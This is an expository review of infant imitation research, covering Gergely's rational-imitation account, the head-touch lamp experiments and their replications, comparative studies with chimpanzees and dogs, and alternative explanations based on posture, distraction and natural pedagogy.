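# Rational imitation and overimitation in children as evidence on how means are told from ends

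## What copying can reveal about means and ends

Rational imitation and overimitation are two patterns in the way young children copy adults. In rational imitation, a child copies an unusual way of doing something more often when the adult chose it freely than when circumstances forced it. Psychologists have looked for this mainly in infants a little over a year old. In overimitation, which is a habit of older children, a child copies steps that visibly contribute nothing to the outcome, and does so more often than children who have seen no demonstration perform them. Both terms describe behavior without explaining its cause. The patterns interest psychologists because children do not copy everything, and what a child copies or leaves out is evidence of how the child separates the purpose of an action from the way the adult happened to do it.

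A single demonstration is rarely enough to tell means from ends. Suppose a child watches a woman take a jar of biscuits from a shelf, rap the lid twice with a spoon, unscrew it and take out a biscuit. Every step is easy to explain except the rapping. It may be necessary, because the lid has a catch that only a knock releases. Perhaps circumstances forced it, because syrup had glued the lid down that morning and she would normally just unscrew it. It may be a convention, if people in this family always rap before opening a jar. Or it may be an end in itself, because she likes the sound.

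The child sees the same spoon, lid and biscuit in all four cases, and the readings differ only about things the child has not seen.

| Reading of the rap | What happens if someone leaves it out | When the child has reason to copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The jar stays shut | Whenever the child wants a biscuit |
| Forced by circumstances | The jar stays shut that morning and opens on other days | When the lid is stuck for the child too |
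| Convention | The jar opens, but not in the family's way | When the child wants to do as the family does |
| Wanted for itself | The jar opens without the sound | When the child wants the sound too |

A means is something a person does because it leads to something else. If the rap is necessary, or if the syrup forced it, then the rap is a means and the loosened lid is a subgoal, a state that someone seeks because it leads to a further goal. The biscuit is the final goal, the outcome the woman takes the other steps to reach. It is final only relative to the stretch of behaviour in view, since she might go on to feed the biscuit to a dog. A convention is a way of acting that people follow because their group acts that way, and not because the outcome requires it. If the woman wants the rap for itself, it is also a final goal.

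On the last two readings the rap is a causally irrelevant step, because she would get the biscuit without it. But it is irrelevant only to that outcome. People all over the world regularly watch dance and ritual, as Schachner and Carey (2013) note, and an observer who insists on finding an outside result for every movement will misunderstand them.

Copying comes in two forms that carry different information. In imitation, the child reproduces the adult's action, including the rap. In emulation, the child reproduces the result by any method that suits the child, such as prising the lid off with both hands. The Hungarian psychologist György Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes a study by Harold Bekkering and colleagues in which an adult touched one of his ears and asked children aged 3 to 6 to copy him. Sometimes he used the hand on the same side as the ear, and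 sometimes he reached across his body with the other hand. The children almost always touched the correct ear, but when he had reached across, they very often used the nearer hand, keeping the end but choosing an easier means.

If a child reaches the same goal by replacing one of the demonstrated steps, that is fairly good evidence that the child treats the step as replaceable. Faithful copying is much harder to interpret. A child who sees a woman rap the lid of a jar might copy her because the rap seems necessary, because it seems expected, or because it looks like fun. A child whose own jar is sticky might also rap the lid for the same reason the woman did.

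### The principle of rational action

Observers can narrow the options if they assume that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra called this assumption the principle of rational action and proposed that one-year-olds rely on it. The principle relates the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation. On their account, an infant can apply it without any idea of beliefs or desires, because all three are facts about the visible world, present or future.

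In symbols, let A(s) be the set of actions open to an agent in situation s, and let c(a) be the cost of an action a in time or effort. An agent with goal g then performs whichever action in A(s) brings about g at the lowest cost. Say a man wants to reach a door, the straight path costs 5 steps and a curved path costs 8. Any two of the three terms now give information about the third:

- An observer who knows the goal and sees a clear floor can predict the action, which is the straight path.
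- If the man takes the curved path and the door is plainly his goal, the observer can infer a constraint, such as a low table hidden from view.
- If he takes the curved path across a floor that is plainly clear, the observer can infer that the door was not his goal, or not his only one. He may have wanted to pass the window.

Inferring a constraint or a goal seldom yields a single answer, since many obstacles would justify the same detour and many goals would fit the same path, but it does rule out many alternatives. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) write that one goal allows many means and one movement can serve many goals, but that assuming actions are efficient limits the possibilities.

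The principle can help the child notice that the rap on the jar is odd, but not decide among the four readings of it. The child knows the action, believes the biscuit is the goal and sees an ordinary lid. If all of this were correct and complete, the rap would be wasted effort, so at least one part must be wrong or incomplete. There may be a catch or some syrup, or the woman may have wanted something besides the biscuit.

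### Infants and the missing barrier

The first evidence that infants use such a principle came from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). Its method relies on how long infants look at events. They look less and less at an event that keeps repeating, and tend to look longer again when something unexpected happens.

The 12-month-olds in the study watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new events. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The jump was the more familiar movement, so infants who tracked only how the motion looked should have found the straight path more interesting. Instead, the infants looked longer at the jump,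 and their interest in the straight path did not revive at all.

A control group saw the same jump during the repeated phase, but the rectangle stood behind the small circle and blocked nothing, so the jump was pointless from the start. These infants looked equally long at the two test events. The main group's preference therefore depended on whether the jump had earlier made sense as a way to reach the large circle, rather than on the test events themselves. In their review of this line of work, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report the same pattern in infants from 6 to 12 months.

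Later experiments by the same group, which Gergely summarises, hid either the constraint on an action or its goal from 12-month-olds. In one, a screen covered the spot over which the small circle jumped. Infants looked longer when the screen lifted to reveal nothing than when it revealed an obstacle, as if they had inferred that an obstacle was there. In the other, a large ball followed a small one around a pair of obstacles and out of sight. When the balls came back into view, infants looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small one than if it caught it, so they seem to have inferred that the large ball's goal was to catch the small one.

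Infants seem to expect efficiency in effort as well as distance. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues showed infants a rectangle that had to pass through a wall to reach a circle, either by squeezing through a narrow gap on the direct route or by making a detour to a wide one. Infants who had earlier seen the rectangle squeeze only when it had no other way through looked longer when it took the narrow gap instead of the wide one, apparently because they expected it to take the longer but easier route.

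Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the barrier result but rejected the explanation in terms of rationality. On their view, infants attribute a goal to the circle and expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when conditions change, which takes motor competence rather than reason. They also asked what infants would make of a circle that jumped higher than it needed to, or turned somersaults on the way over. The control group is the weak point of their account, because those infants saw the circle take the same path to the same target every time and still formed no expectation about it. Premack and Premack conceded that no theory of theirs predicted this, whereas it follows directly if infants need a path to be efficient before they treat the end of it as a goal. The dispute matters less for the question of copying, because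 both sides hold that an infant expects an agent to drop a detour once the reason for it has gone.

Infants also seem to expect efficient reaching without having practised going around obstacles themselves. Skerry and colleagues worked with 3-month-olds, who cannot yet grasp objects, and gave some of them mittens that stuck to toys so that they could pick the toys up from a table. These infants later looked longer when an adult kept reaching in an arc after a barrier was gone. Infants who had no mitten training, or whose mittens did not stick, did not look longer. The training included no barriers, so the infants can hardly have learned about efficient detours from it.

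Researchers today trust looking times as evidence about groups of infants, with some reservations. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found a small but reliable tendency to look longer at unexpected events (0.29 standard deviations, with mixed signs of publication bias). In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that several well-known infant findings did not hold up in very large samples, and that longer looking might mean surprise, interest or confusion.

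Adults' judgements of where they last saw a moving hand provide a check that does not depend on looking times. In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) showed 85 adults films of a hand reaching for an object. The hand vanished partway, and the viewers touched the screen where they had last seen it. They placed it about 9 pixels lower when it had arched over empty space than when it had arched over an obstacle, although the true position was the same. When the hand had reached straight towards an obstacle, their placements shifted upwards by about 6 pixels. The viewers' judgements were biased towards the path an efficient reach would have taken.

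### The lamp and the forehead

A memory experiment from seven years before the barrier study does not fit well with all this. In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, Meltzoff (1988) tested whether 14-month-olds could remember an action for a week and then perform it for the first time. He showed 12 infants six objects, each with its own action. One was a box with a translucent orange panel on top. The adult bent forward from the waist and touched the panel with his forehead, and the panel lit up. He did this three times in 20 seconds, with the box out of the infant's reach. Meltzoff chose the action because none of the more than two dozen infants in pilot work had done it unprompted.

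A week later the infants came back, and each had 20 seconds with the box. Eight of the 12 touched the panel with their foreheads or strained to within about 10 centimetres of it, which Meltzoff also counted. None of the 24 infants in two control groups did either. Half of these had never seen the objects, and the other half had watched the adult put his hands on the sides of the box while he lit the panel with a foot switch, so they knew that it could light up and that the adult had handled it. Results for another of the six objects show why such controls matter. Ten of the 12 infants who had seen the adult push a button pushed it themselves, but so did 17 of the 24 who had not.

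The difference between eight of 12 and none of 24 is far too large to be due to chance. The exact rate is less certain, since eight of 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 90 per cent. Meltzoff scored head touches but did not report how many infants pressed the panel with a hand. He had also switched the light off for the second visit to avoid prompting anyone by accident, so an infant who tried a hand and got no light had some reason to try the forehead next.

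Even so, most of the infants bent down and pressed the panel with their foreheads, which seems to violate the principle of rational action. Their hands were free, and a hand is quicker and easier to use. If they wanted the light, they should have emulated, pressing the panel with a palm, just as the older children in Bekkering's study used the nearer hand. Infants of 12 months look longer when a circle makes a needless jump, and these infants were two months older. Meltzoff himself later concluded, in a line Gergely quotes, that infants "imitate the means used, not solely the general ends achieved".

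The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the barrier study measures what infants expect of others and the lamp task measures what they do themselves. An infant could expect efficiency in others and still copy whatever an interesting adult does. Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, took roughly that view and traced the copying to a human tendency to identify with adults. Gergely objected that a general urge to copy cannot explain why children copy so selectively, and looked for a way the head touch could seem efficient to an infant. The adult in Meltzoff's demonstration had his hands free and did not use them. An infant who assumes that adults act efficiently might conclude that using the forehead had some advantage the infant could not see, and copy the head touch to find out what it was. That is the "necessary" reading of the odd step. But an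 infant who took the head touch for the customary way to work the lamp, or for a game worth playing, would have done the same. Meltzoff's design could not tell these possibilities apart because the adult's hands were free every time. Gergely's group therefore repeated the task with one change, an adult whose hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders.

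## The head-touch experiment and the inference behind it

Gergely ran the new version of the lamp task with Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, and they published it in 2002. Twenty-seven 14-month-olds watched an adult light the box by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. For 14 of them, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket closed around herself with both hands. For the other 13, she had the blanket over her shoulders but her hands lay free on the table. A week later, each infant had 20 seconds with the box.

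Nine of the 13 infants who had seen the adult with free hands touched the box with their heads (69 per cent), close to the eight of 12 in Meltzoff's study. Only three of the 14 who had seen the adult with busy hands did so (21 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. Because the groups were small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent for free hands and from about 5 to 50 per cent for busy hands.

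Every infant in both groups touched the box with a hand. The groups differed in how many infants touched it with the head as well. Gergely, Bekkering and Király attributed the hand touches to a second, automatic process. On their view, remembering that a touch lit the box triggers the response that infants most strongly associate with touching things, which is to reach out a hand. They thought the head touch required reasoning.

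### From the adult's hands to the infant's

In the proposed reasoning, the infant applies the principle of rational action twice, first to judge whether the adult acted efficiently in her situation, and then to work out what would be efficient in its own.

| Step | Adult's hands hold the blanket | Adult's hands are free |
|---|---|---|
| What is her goal? | To light the box | To light the box |
| What constrains her? | She cannot press with a hand without letting go of the blanket | Nothing the infant can see |
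| Was the head her best available means? | Yes, because her hands were busy | Only if the head has some advantage on this box |
| What should an infant with free hands do? | Press with a hand | Press with the head |

While the adult is holding the blanket, a hand press is not in A(s), the set of actions open to her. Her use of the head therefore doesn't show whether the effort it takes, c(head), is higher or lower than c(hand). The infant can still believe that using a hand is easier, and since a hand press is in the infant's own set, it should use its hand.

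When the adult's hands are free, she could press the box with her hand or her head, and she uses her head. If she is acting efficiently, either using her head takes no more effort than using her hand on this box, or a hand press does not light it. The infant came to the demonstration believing that a hand press would light the box and take less effort. It must give up either that belief or the assumption that the adult was acting efficiently towards the goal the infant attributed to her. Gergely proposes that it gives up the belief.

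The infant therefore infers from the adult's behaviour that using the head must offer some advantage in operating the lamp, without seeing what the advantage is. Without this inference, the principle of rational action would explain why the infant might be surprised by the head touch, but not why the infant would copy it. The inference is open to question, because the infant could instead revise its idea of the goal and take the head touch for a convention or a game. The blanket does not rule out those readings, since it changes only whether the adult had to use the head.

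Some of Tomasello's colleagues prefer a looser version of the inference. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, write that the blanket lets infants treat the head touch as "explained away", whereas an adult who uses her head with her hands free must have had a good reason. The reason need not be efficiency. On this version, the infant understands that the adult chose one plan over another but not why, and may copy her to find out. Unlike Gergely's stricter version, this leaves room for conventions.

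### A locked door, tied hands and a choice of tools

If infants reason in this way, the same pattern should appear in tasks other than the head-touch one. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, built a cardboard house with a door and a wide chimney. An adult walked a toy dog up the path, paused at the door, nudged the dog forward twice and then made it leap down the chimney. Half of the 32 infants saw this with the door locked and half with it wide open. The door was always open when the infants took their turn.

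Of the 16 infants who had seen the open door, 13 used the chimney at least once in two turns, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door. The locked door affected what the infants did even though they never faced it themselves. Schwier and colleagues argue that this is stronger evidence than looking times, since an infant can look longer at a needless detour just because it is unusual, without understanding why people choose one route over another.

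However, the groups did not differ reliably on the first turn, and most of the gap came from the second. Eight infants used both routes within a single turn, and they always took the door first. They had just got the dog in through the door, so it is very unlikely that they then used the chimney because they thought the door would not work. Playing a game or wanting to do it the adult's way explains that sequence better than a belief that the chimney had a hidden advantage.

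Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009), in *The development of rational imitation in 9- and 12-month-old infants*, studied when the pattern begins. They showed infants films of a person lighting a lamp with the head. The person's hands were free in one film, holding a blanket in another, and tied to the table in a third. The 12-month-olds copied selectively only when free hands were compared with tied ones, and the 9-month-olds did not copy selectively in either comparison.

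Infants may find the blanket constraint harder to understand because the adult could let go of the blanket at any moment and holds it only to stay warm. To see the head touch as forced, an infant has to infer that she has this second goal and will not give it up to light the lamp with her hands. Infants don't need to infer a second goal when an adult's hands are tied or a door is locked, which may be why the 12-month-olds in the dog-house study responded to the constraint.

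Studies with tools found a similar result. *Rational tool use and tool choice in human infants and great apes* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies in which 14-month-olds used a tool more often after seeing someone choose it freely than after seeing someone who had to use it. In two of the studies the infants could use their bare hands instead, and in the third they could pick a more usual tool. But an infant in a tool task might attend only to how the tool moves and ignore the person's choice, so Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) returned to body actions in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model’s Constraints*.

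Gellén and Buttelmann also showed each of their 82 infants both kinds of demonstration. In the 2002 experiment each infant had seen only one kind, so the free-hands group might by chance have contained more infants who copy everything. The two actions were the head touch and sitting down on a box on the floor. The adult performed one with her hands free and the other with her hands full, holding either the blanket or an empty cardboard box. Each infant saw each action in two rounds and had a turn straight after each one.

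The 70 infants with usable turns in both conditions copied within the first 20 seconds on an average of about 19 per cent of turns when the demonstrator's hands were free and 8 per cent when they were full. The first turn of infants who began with the head touch and a lamp most closely matches the original experiment. On that turn, 4 of the 9 infants who saw free hands copied, and none of the 13 who saw full hands did.

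So the same infants do adjust their copying to the adult's circumstances, but the effect is weaker than the figures from 2002 suggest. Infants copied on fewer than one turn in five even when the adult's hands were free. The difference between free and full hands also depended on which box came first, which the inference about efficiency does not predict. Infants who began with a box that lit up copied on 22.5 per cent of turns when the adult's hands were free and on 5 per cent when they were full. For those who began with a box that played a melody, the rates were 13 and 12 per cent. Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that the sound drew attention away from the adult, or made infants want to explore the box with their hands.

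### Chimpanzees and dogs

Chimpanzees raised by humans seemed at first to show the same pattern. In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, 2007), a man operated six devices with his forehead or foot or by sitting on them, sometimes with his hands free and sometimes with them occupied. According to the figures that Gellén and Buttelmann give, the chimpanzees copied the odd action on 37.5 per cent of trials when his hands were free and on 18.8 per cent when they were occupied.

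Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, gives slightly different rates (41.7 and 16.7 per cent) and is cautious about the result. The difference was only marginal on the first trial and disappeared on the second. When the man's hands were free, the chimpanzees copied sitting half the time but copied the head press, the least familiar of the three actions, only 18.8 per cent of the time. Almost all results from apes not raised by humans have been negative, with orangutans a possible exception. *Rational tool use and tool choice in human infants and great apes* likewise concludes that only some apes understand others' actions as rational choices.

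A failure to copy is weak evidence about what an ape understands. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them*, found that chimpanzees could tell when a person was using bodily actions that had solved a problem before, but did not copy those actions on their own turn. Copying requires wanting to do things the other's way as well as understanding what the other did, so an infant's failure to copy a head touch is also weak evidence about what the infant understands.

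The evidence from dogs is more contested. In 2007 Friederike Range and colleagues had a trained dog pull down a wooden rod with her paw to release food. Dogs that had seen no demonstration mostly used their mouths (11 of 13). When the demonstrator's mouth was free, 15 of 18 observers used a paw on their first success. When she was carrying a ball in her mouth, which could explain why she used her paw, only 4 of 19 did. The result looked much like the infants', but it disappeared after the first trial.

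Kaminski, Nitzschner and colleagues (2010), in *Do dogs distinguish rational from irrational acts?*, noticed a gap in the design. In the infant study the adult had worn the blanket in both conditions, whereas the dogs saw a ball only in the condition where the mouth was busy. Seeing a ball might simply make a dog want to bite. They added a condition in which the demonstrator's mouth was free but a ball hung untouched from the apparatus:

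| What the dogs saw | Used a paw on first success |
|---|---|
| No demonstration, no ball | 15 of 24 |
| Mouth free, no ball | 9 of 16 |
| Ball in the demonstrator's mouth | 6 of 17 |
| Mouth free, ball hanging nearby | 3 of 11 |

The dogs used their mouths more whenever a ball was present, whether or not it got in the demonstrator's way. Dogs that copy what they see, unless a ball prompts them to use their mouths, could also have produced Range's original result without reasoning about the demonstrator's constraints.

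The follow-up does not settle the matter, though, because its dogs, unlike those in the original study, had no preference for the mouth when they saw no demonstration. To such dogs, another dog's use of a paw is not an odd choice that needs explaining. Kaminski and colleagues had trained every dog in both actions beforehand and excluded 98 that did not pass, which may have removed the preference. Huber, Range and Virányi (2012), in *Dogs imitate selectively, not necessarily rationally*, call this difference the most critical one between the studies and reject the idea that the ball could account for their own result.

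A second experiment by Kaminski and colleagues did not use the rod. A woman pointed out hidden food with her leg, either while holding a heavy book or with her empty arms stretched out. The 42 dogs followed the leg more often than chance in both conditions, with no reliable difference between the two. This is no evidence that the dogs were sensitive to why she used her leg, but a dog looking for food has little reason to care.

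In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) still counts dogs among the selective imitators but leaves open whether they attribute mental states or only weigh the visible action, goal and obstacles. Gergely's version of the inference requires only this weighing. Either way, the dispute over the ball is useful for the infant research because it shows that an object that serves as a constraint can easily affect an observer in some other way too.

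### What would count against the account

The account risks explaining any outcome, a weakness that testing more species and more tasks cannot fix. If an infant copies the head touch, it is said to have judged the head to be efficient, and if it does not, it is said to have judged its hand to be efficient. Nobody has to specify the head's advantage, and the main evidence that an infant believes in one is that it copied. The automatic hand response makes the account even harder to disprove, because it explains why infants who have supposedly concluded that the head is better still reach out a hand.

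This objection seems right for a single infant, since no mixture of head and hand touches in 20 seconds would show that the infant had not been reasoning about efficiency. But the account does predict a difference between groups. Infants should copy the head touch less often when an obstacle kept the demonstrator from using the normal method. If they had copied it more often after seeing busy hands, or equally often in large samples, hidden advantages of the head touch could not have explained the result.

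More precise tests need independent evidence of how hard the infant thinks each action is for the adult. One such test gives the adult a burden that does not affect the action, such as tied feet. Infants should then copy her as often as when she is unburdened. If they copy less, that would suggest the burden matters for some reason other than explaining her choice of action. The ball hanging from the apparatus was a similar test for dogs.

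The inference could also be tested by changing the infant's own situation. The infants in these experiments always had free hands when they took their turn. Infants who had to hold something with both hands should use their heads after either demonstration, so the difference between the groups should shrink or disappear. If they still copied mainly the adult whose hands were free, they would not be working out the best means for themselves.

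The third test is what infants do once they know that a hand works, and there is already some evidence on this. Gellén and Buttelmann reason that an infant who has lit the box by hand should be less inclined to believe that using the head has an advantage, so on Gergely's account copying after a hands-free demonstration might fall from the first turn to the second. They report that it rose instead. The rise is slight in the first pair of turns, where the percentages correspond to 7 of 37 infants and then 8 of 30, but there is no sign of a fall. Infants managed to operate the box by hand on only about two-thirds of the turns in which they touched it, so not all of them had clear evidence that a hand works. Even so, the gap in the dog-house study opened on the second turn, when belief in a hidden advantage should have been fading.

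The order in which infants act supports the same conclusion. In the 2017 study, infants first touched the head-touch boxes with a hand in 98 per cent of cases, and the sitting ones in 96 per cent. If infants thought the head was the better tool, some of them ought to have started with it. An automatic reach could explain the first touch, but not why an infant who has just lit the lamp by hand then bends down and uses its forehead.

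These results count against the claim that infants copy the head touch because they think it works better. They are easier to fit with the looser claim that infants infer only that the adult had some reason, but this is because the looser claim rules out fewer results. The reason might be efficiency, custom or fun, and repeating the demonstration might make the adult's choice seem more deliberate or make the infant lose interest.

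Both versions predict that copying will not change when the adult's reasons stay the same and only the look of the scene is different. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how much the surroundings of the head touch stood out and got results opposite to those the rational account predicts.

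## Posture, distraction or teaching as explanations of the head-touch result

An adult who holds a blanket closed can't use her hands, but she also has them off the table and her whole upper body covered. Either of these other differences from an adult with free hands might make infants copy her less often, even if they don't think about why she used her head. The psychologist Markus Paulus and his colleagues believe that the position of her hands explains the result, while Beisert's group points to the odd sight of the blanket. Gergely's own group has also revised its explanation and argues that infants copy the head touch because they think the adult is teaching them something.

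### Where the adult puts her hands

Paulus (2012) says in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* that infants who bend down to the lamp always put their hands on the table beside it to keep steady. An adult can lean forward from the waist and hold herself up with her back muscles, but a 14-month-old has a heavy head on a short body and would probably topple onto the lamp without a hand on the table.

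Paulus combines this observation with motor resonance, in which watching an action activates the watcher's own motor system, more strongly if the watcher can perform the action. The adult with free hands rested them on either side of the lamp, where infants put theirs, while the adult in the blanket bent down unsupported, which infants cannot do. Seeing her lean on her hands would therefore prime an infant to make the same movement much more than seeing her bend without them. On this account, the infant does not need to understand what she wanted or what prevented her from using her hands.

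Posture and reasoning make different predictions when an adult's hands are free but off the table, or busy but on it. In 2011 Paulus tested both cases with a group that included Bekkering, who had worked on the 2002 experiment. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe the five versions of the demonstration, which included the two original ones:

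| Adult's hands during the head touch | Free to press the lamp? | On the table? | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting beside the lamp | Yes | Yes | High |
| Holding the blanket closed | No | No | Low |
| Raised in the air | Yes | No | Low |
| Hanging under a blanket that a large button held shut | Yes | No | Low |
| Resting on the table with a ball in each | No | Yes | High |

Copying depended on whether the hands were on the table. The raised-hands result is the hardest to reconcile with Gergely's original account, because infants could see that the hands were free and, on that account, should have inferred that using the head had some advantage. The result with the balls is weaker evidence, because a person can let go of a soft ball in an instant, so infants may not have thought that holding one stopped the demonstrator from pressing the lamp by hand.

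A companion paper from the same year added a second condition for copying, that the action must have a noticeable effect. In reply, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, objected mainly that infants may not understand that a button can hold a blanket shut. The adult did show beforehand that she could use her hands, for example by moving her chair, but they were out of sight when she bent down. An infant might have assumed that they were holding the blanket from inside, which would make the button version equivalent to the busy-hands version.

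This is a reasonable objection to the button, but it doesn't apply to the raised hands, which stayed in view. It is also hard to apply to another version in the companion paper. There the adult, in her buttoned blanket, pressed the lamp with a hand and nothing happened, then pressed it with her head and it lit up. Infants who had just seen that only the head worked still copied the head touch less often than infants in the ordinary free-hands version.

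Buttelmann and Zmyj give two further replies to this result. The first is that the rational account makes no clear prediction here, since the adult and the infant face the same obstacle. But if a hand press does not light the lamp for either of them, the head is the best means for both, so under the principle of rational action the infant should use it. Their second, better reply is that the experimenters had switched the lamp off before giving it to the infants, so an infant who tried a hand may have decided the lamp was broken. But Meltzoff had also switched his lamp off, and most of the infants he tested still copied him.

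Posture might explain part of the blanket result, but it cannot be the only reason infants copy selectively. In a study by Zmyj and colleagues, 12-month-olds copied an adult less often when her hands were tied to the table than when they were free, although her hands were on the table in both cases. In the dog-house study, the constraint was a locked door and did not involve the adult's posture.

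Heimann and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which Paulus mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without propping themselves up. Infants copied equally often whether the adult's hands were free or not. The posture account predicts this, because infants who need no support can match either demonstration. But the result supports the account less than it seems to, because other researchers have found no difference between the two conditions even with an ordinary lamp on an ordinary table.

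Paulus argues more generally that one-year-olds lack the abilities that rational imitation would require. To judge that the adult could have used her hands, an infant must know what other people are able to do, and two-and-a-half-year-olds still have trouble choosing a helper who is physically capable of a task. The infant must also match the adult's body parts to its own. When 20-month-olds saw someone put stickers on another person and had to put theirs in the same places, they got about 20 per cent right. Finally, the infant must think about what could have happened but did not. Three- and four-year-olds who had watched a ball roll out of one branch of a forked tube were right only 66 per cent of the time about whether it could have gone anywhere else, against 50 per cent for guessing.

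These tasks require a child to follow instructions and to answer a question or make a deliberate choice, so a child may fail them and still respond to the same facts in simpler settings. The infants who looked longer at a needless jump already distinguished a necessary detour from an unnecessary one. The sticker task is also a problem for Paulus, because any infant that copies a head touch has somehow connected the adult's head with its own, however it does on the task. Paulus would answer that the connection is an automatic link between seeing and doing, which an infant cannot use for reasoning. That may be right, but then failing the sticker task does not show that the infant lacks the connection.

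His stronger objection is that the principle of rational action names an ability without explaining it. Saying that infants judge efficiency by applying a principle of efficiency leaves open how they do it and at what age each part of the skill develops.

### The blanket as a distraction

Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket wrapped around the adult may distract infants from the head touch. The blanket is an unusual sight, as is an adult pressing a lamp with her forehead, and an infant looking at the blanket may take in less of the head touch and so be less likely to copy it. On this view, infants would copy the head touch after either demonstration if nothing distracted them.

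The researchers tested 58 infants aged 14 months in four groups. Two groups saw the original demonstrations. For the third group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and kept holding it closed while kicking a ball with the infant, so the blanket was no longer new by the time she lit the lamp. For the fourth group, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table, one on each side of her.

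| Demonstration | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a blanket the infant had got used to | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

Infants who were used to the blanket copied as often as those who saw the adult's hands free, and reliably more often than those who saw the blanket for the first time. If infants reason about constraints, five minutes of watching the adult manage without her hands should have made the constraint clearer and reduced copying. The posture account can't explain this result either, because her hands were never on the table.

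The smiley faces had a less certain effect. Copying fell from 10 of 14 infants to 8 of 15, but this drop was not significant, and neither was the difference between the smiley group and the infants who saw the new blanket. Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend when they ranked the groups from free hands through smiley faces to blanket, but the two ends of that ranking already differed, so almost any figure in between would have produced a trend. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), went well beyond these results by claiming that the smiley faces had reduced copying considerably and that rational thinking "can be ruled out".

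The case for distraction therefore depends largely on 15 infants who got used to the blanket during a warm-up, which may also have affected how they interpreted the head touch. For five minutes they played with someone who did everything without her hands. Some may have taken the head touch as part of the same game. Others may have concluded that she could put the blanket down whenever she liked but preferred not to. A fairer test would let infants get used to the blanket on a different adult, whose hands were free, before they saw the demonstration.

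Beisert and colleagues also reinterpret the results of Paulus's group. They suggest that raised hands and a buttoned blanket are strange and might distract an infant. The adult with the balls had played with them first, so once she stopped, the infant could attend to her head. This explanation fits every case, but only because what counts as distracting was decided after the results were known.

In *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017) measured attention directly by tracking the eyes of 34 infants aged 14 months during the two original demonstrations. The infants looked mostly at the head action, and for about the same time in both versions. This counts against the idea that the blanket draws their gaze away, although infants can look straight at an action and remember little of it. The same infants also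 failed to copy selectively, so there was no difference in copying for distraction to explain. The blanket may still have distracted the infants in Beisert's laboratory but not those in Buttelmann's.

If the blanket distracts infants because it is new, they should copy more once they have seen it before. Gellén and Buttelmann showed each action in two rounds but found too little copying for a good comparison. When the adult's hands were full, the number of infants who copied within the first 20 seconds of their turns rose from 1 of 38 to 2 of 35 in the first task and from 2 of 33 to 5 of 33 in the second. The rise was somewhat larger over the whole response period but still involved only a few infants. Half the demonstrations used the cardboard box instead of the blanket, which also limits the test.

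### Being taught

In all the lamp experiments so far, the adult addressed the infant. She called its name, looked at it, and often looked up again between head touches. These ostensive signals are central to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. The theory starts from the fact that much human knowledge is causally opaque, so a child watching someone use a tool often cannot see the reason for each step. Children would learn slowly if they accepted only what they could work out for themselves. Csibra and Gergely propose that evolution has prepared infants to treat eye contact, their own name and the tone of voice adults use with babies as signs that something new and worth learning is coming.

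Király, Csibra and Gergely applied this theory to the lamp in *Beyond rational imitation* (2013). Király and Gergely had worked on the original experiment, and they accepted the complaint that the original explanation could fit any outcome. The new proposal does not require infants to believe that the head works better than a hand.

Suppose the infant takes the lit lamp to be the final goal. It also learns that the lamp lights up when something touches it, so contact is a subgoal. The infant cannot see why contact produces light, but accepts that it does. It then considers whether the adult made contact in the most efficient way.

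When the demonstrator held the blanket in her hands, she had a reason to use her head, and this fully explains the head touch. The infant's only subgoal is then to make contact with the lamp, which it does with a free hand.

When the adult's hands were free, using her head was not the most efficient action, since a hand press would have been easier. Because she was addressing the infant, the infant assumes that she used her head deliberately and meant it to learn from this. It therefore adds a second, narrower subgoal, which is to make the contact with the head. Only a head touch achieves this, so the adult's behavior is efficient once that subgoal is included. The infant sets aside its expectation of efficiency only for the choice of the head and still applies it to everything else.

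An infant who has learned both subgoals achieves them by emulation, using whatever movement suits it. Király and colleagues expect the infant to press the lamp with a hand to make contact, and also to touch it with some part of its head. Their account allows for infants lighting the lamp by hand and then bending down to it anyway, which was a problem for the idea of a hidden advantage. But it does not really explain why infants use a hand at all. A head touch also makes contact, so an efficient infant would achieve both subgoals with one head touch and skip the hand press. Explaining the hand press still requires the older idea that infants reach for things automatically.

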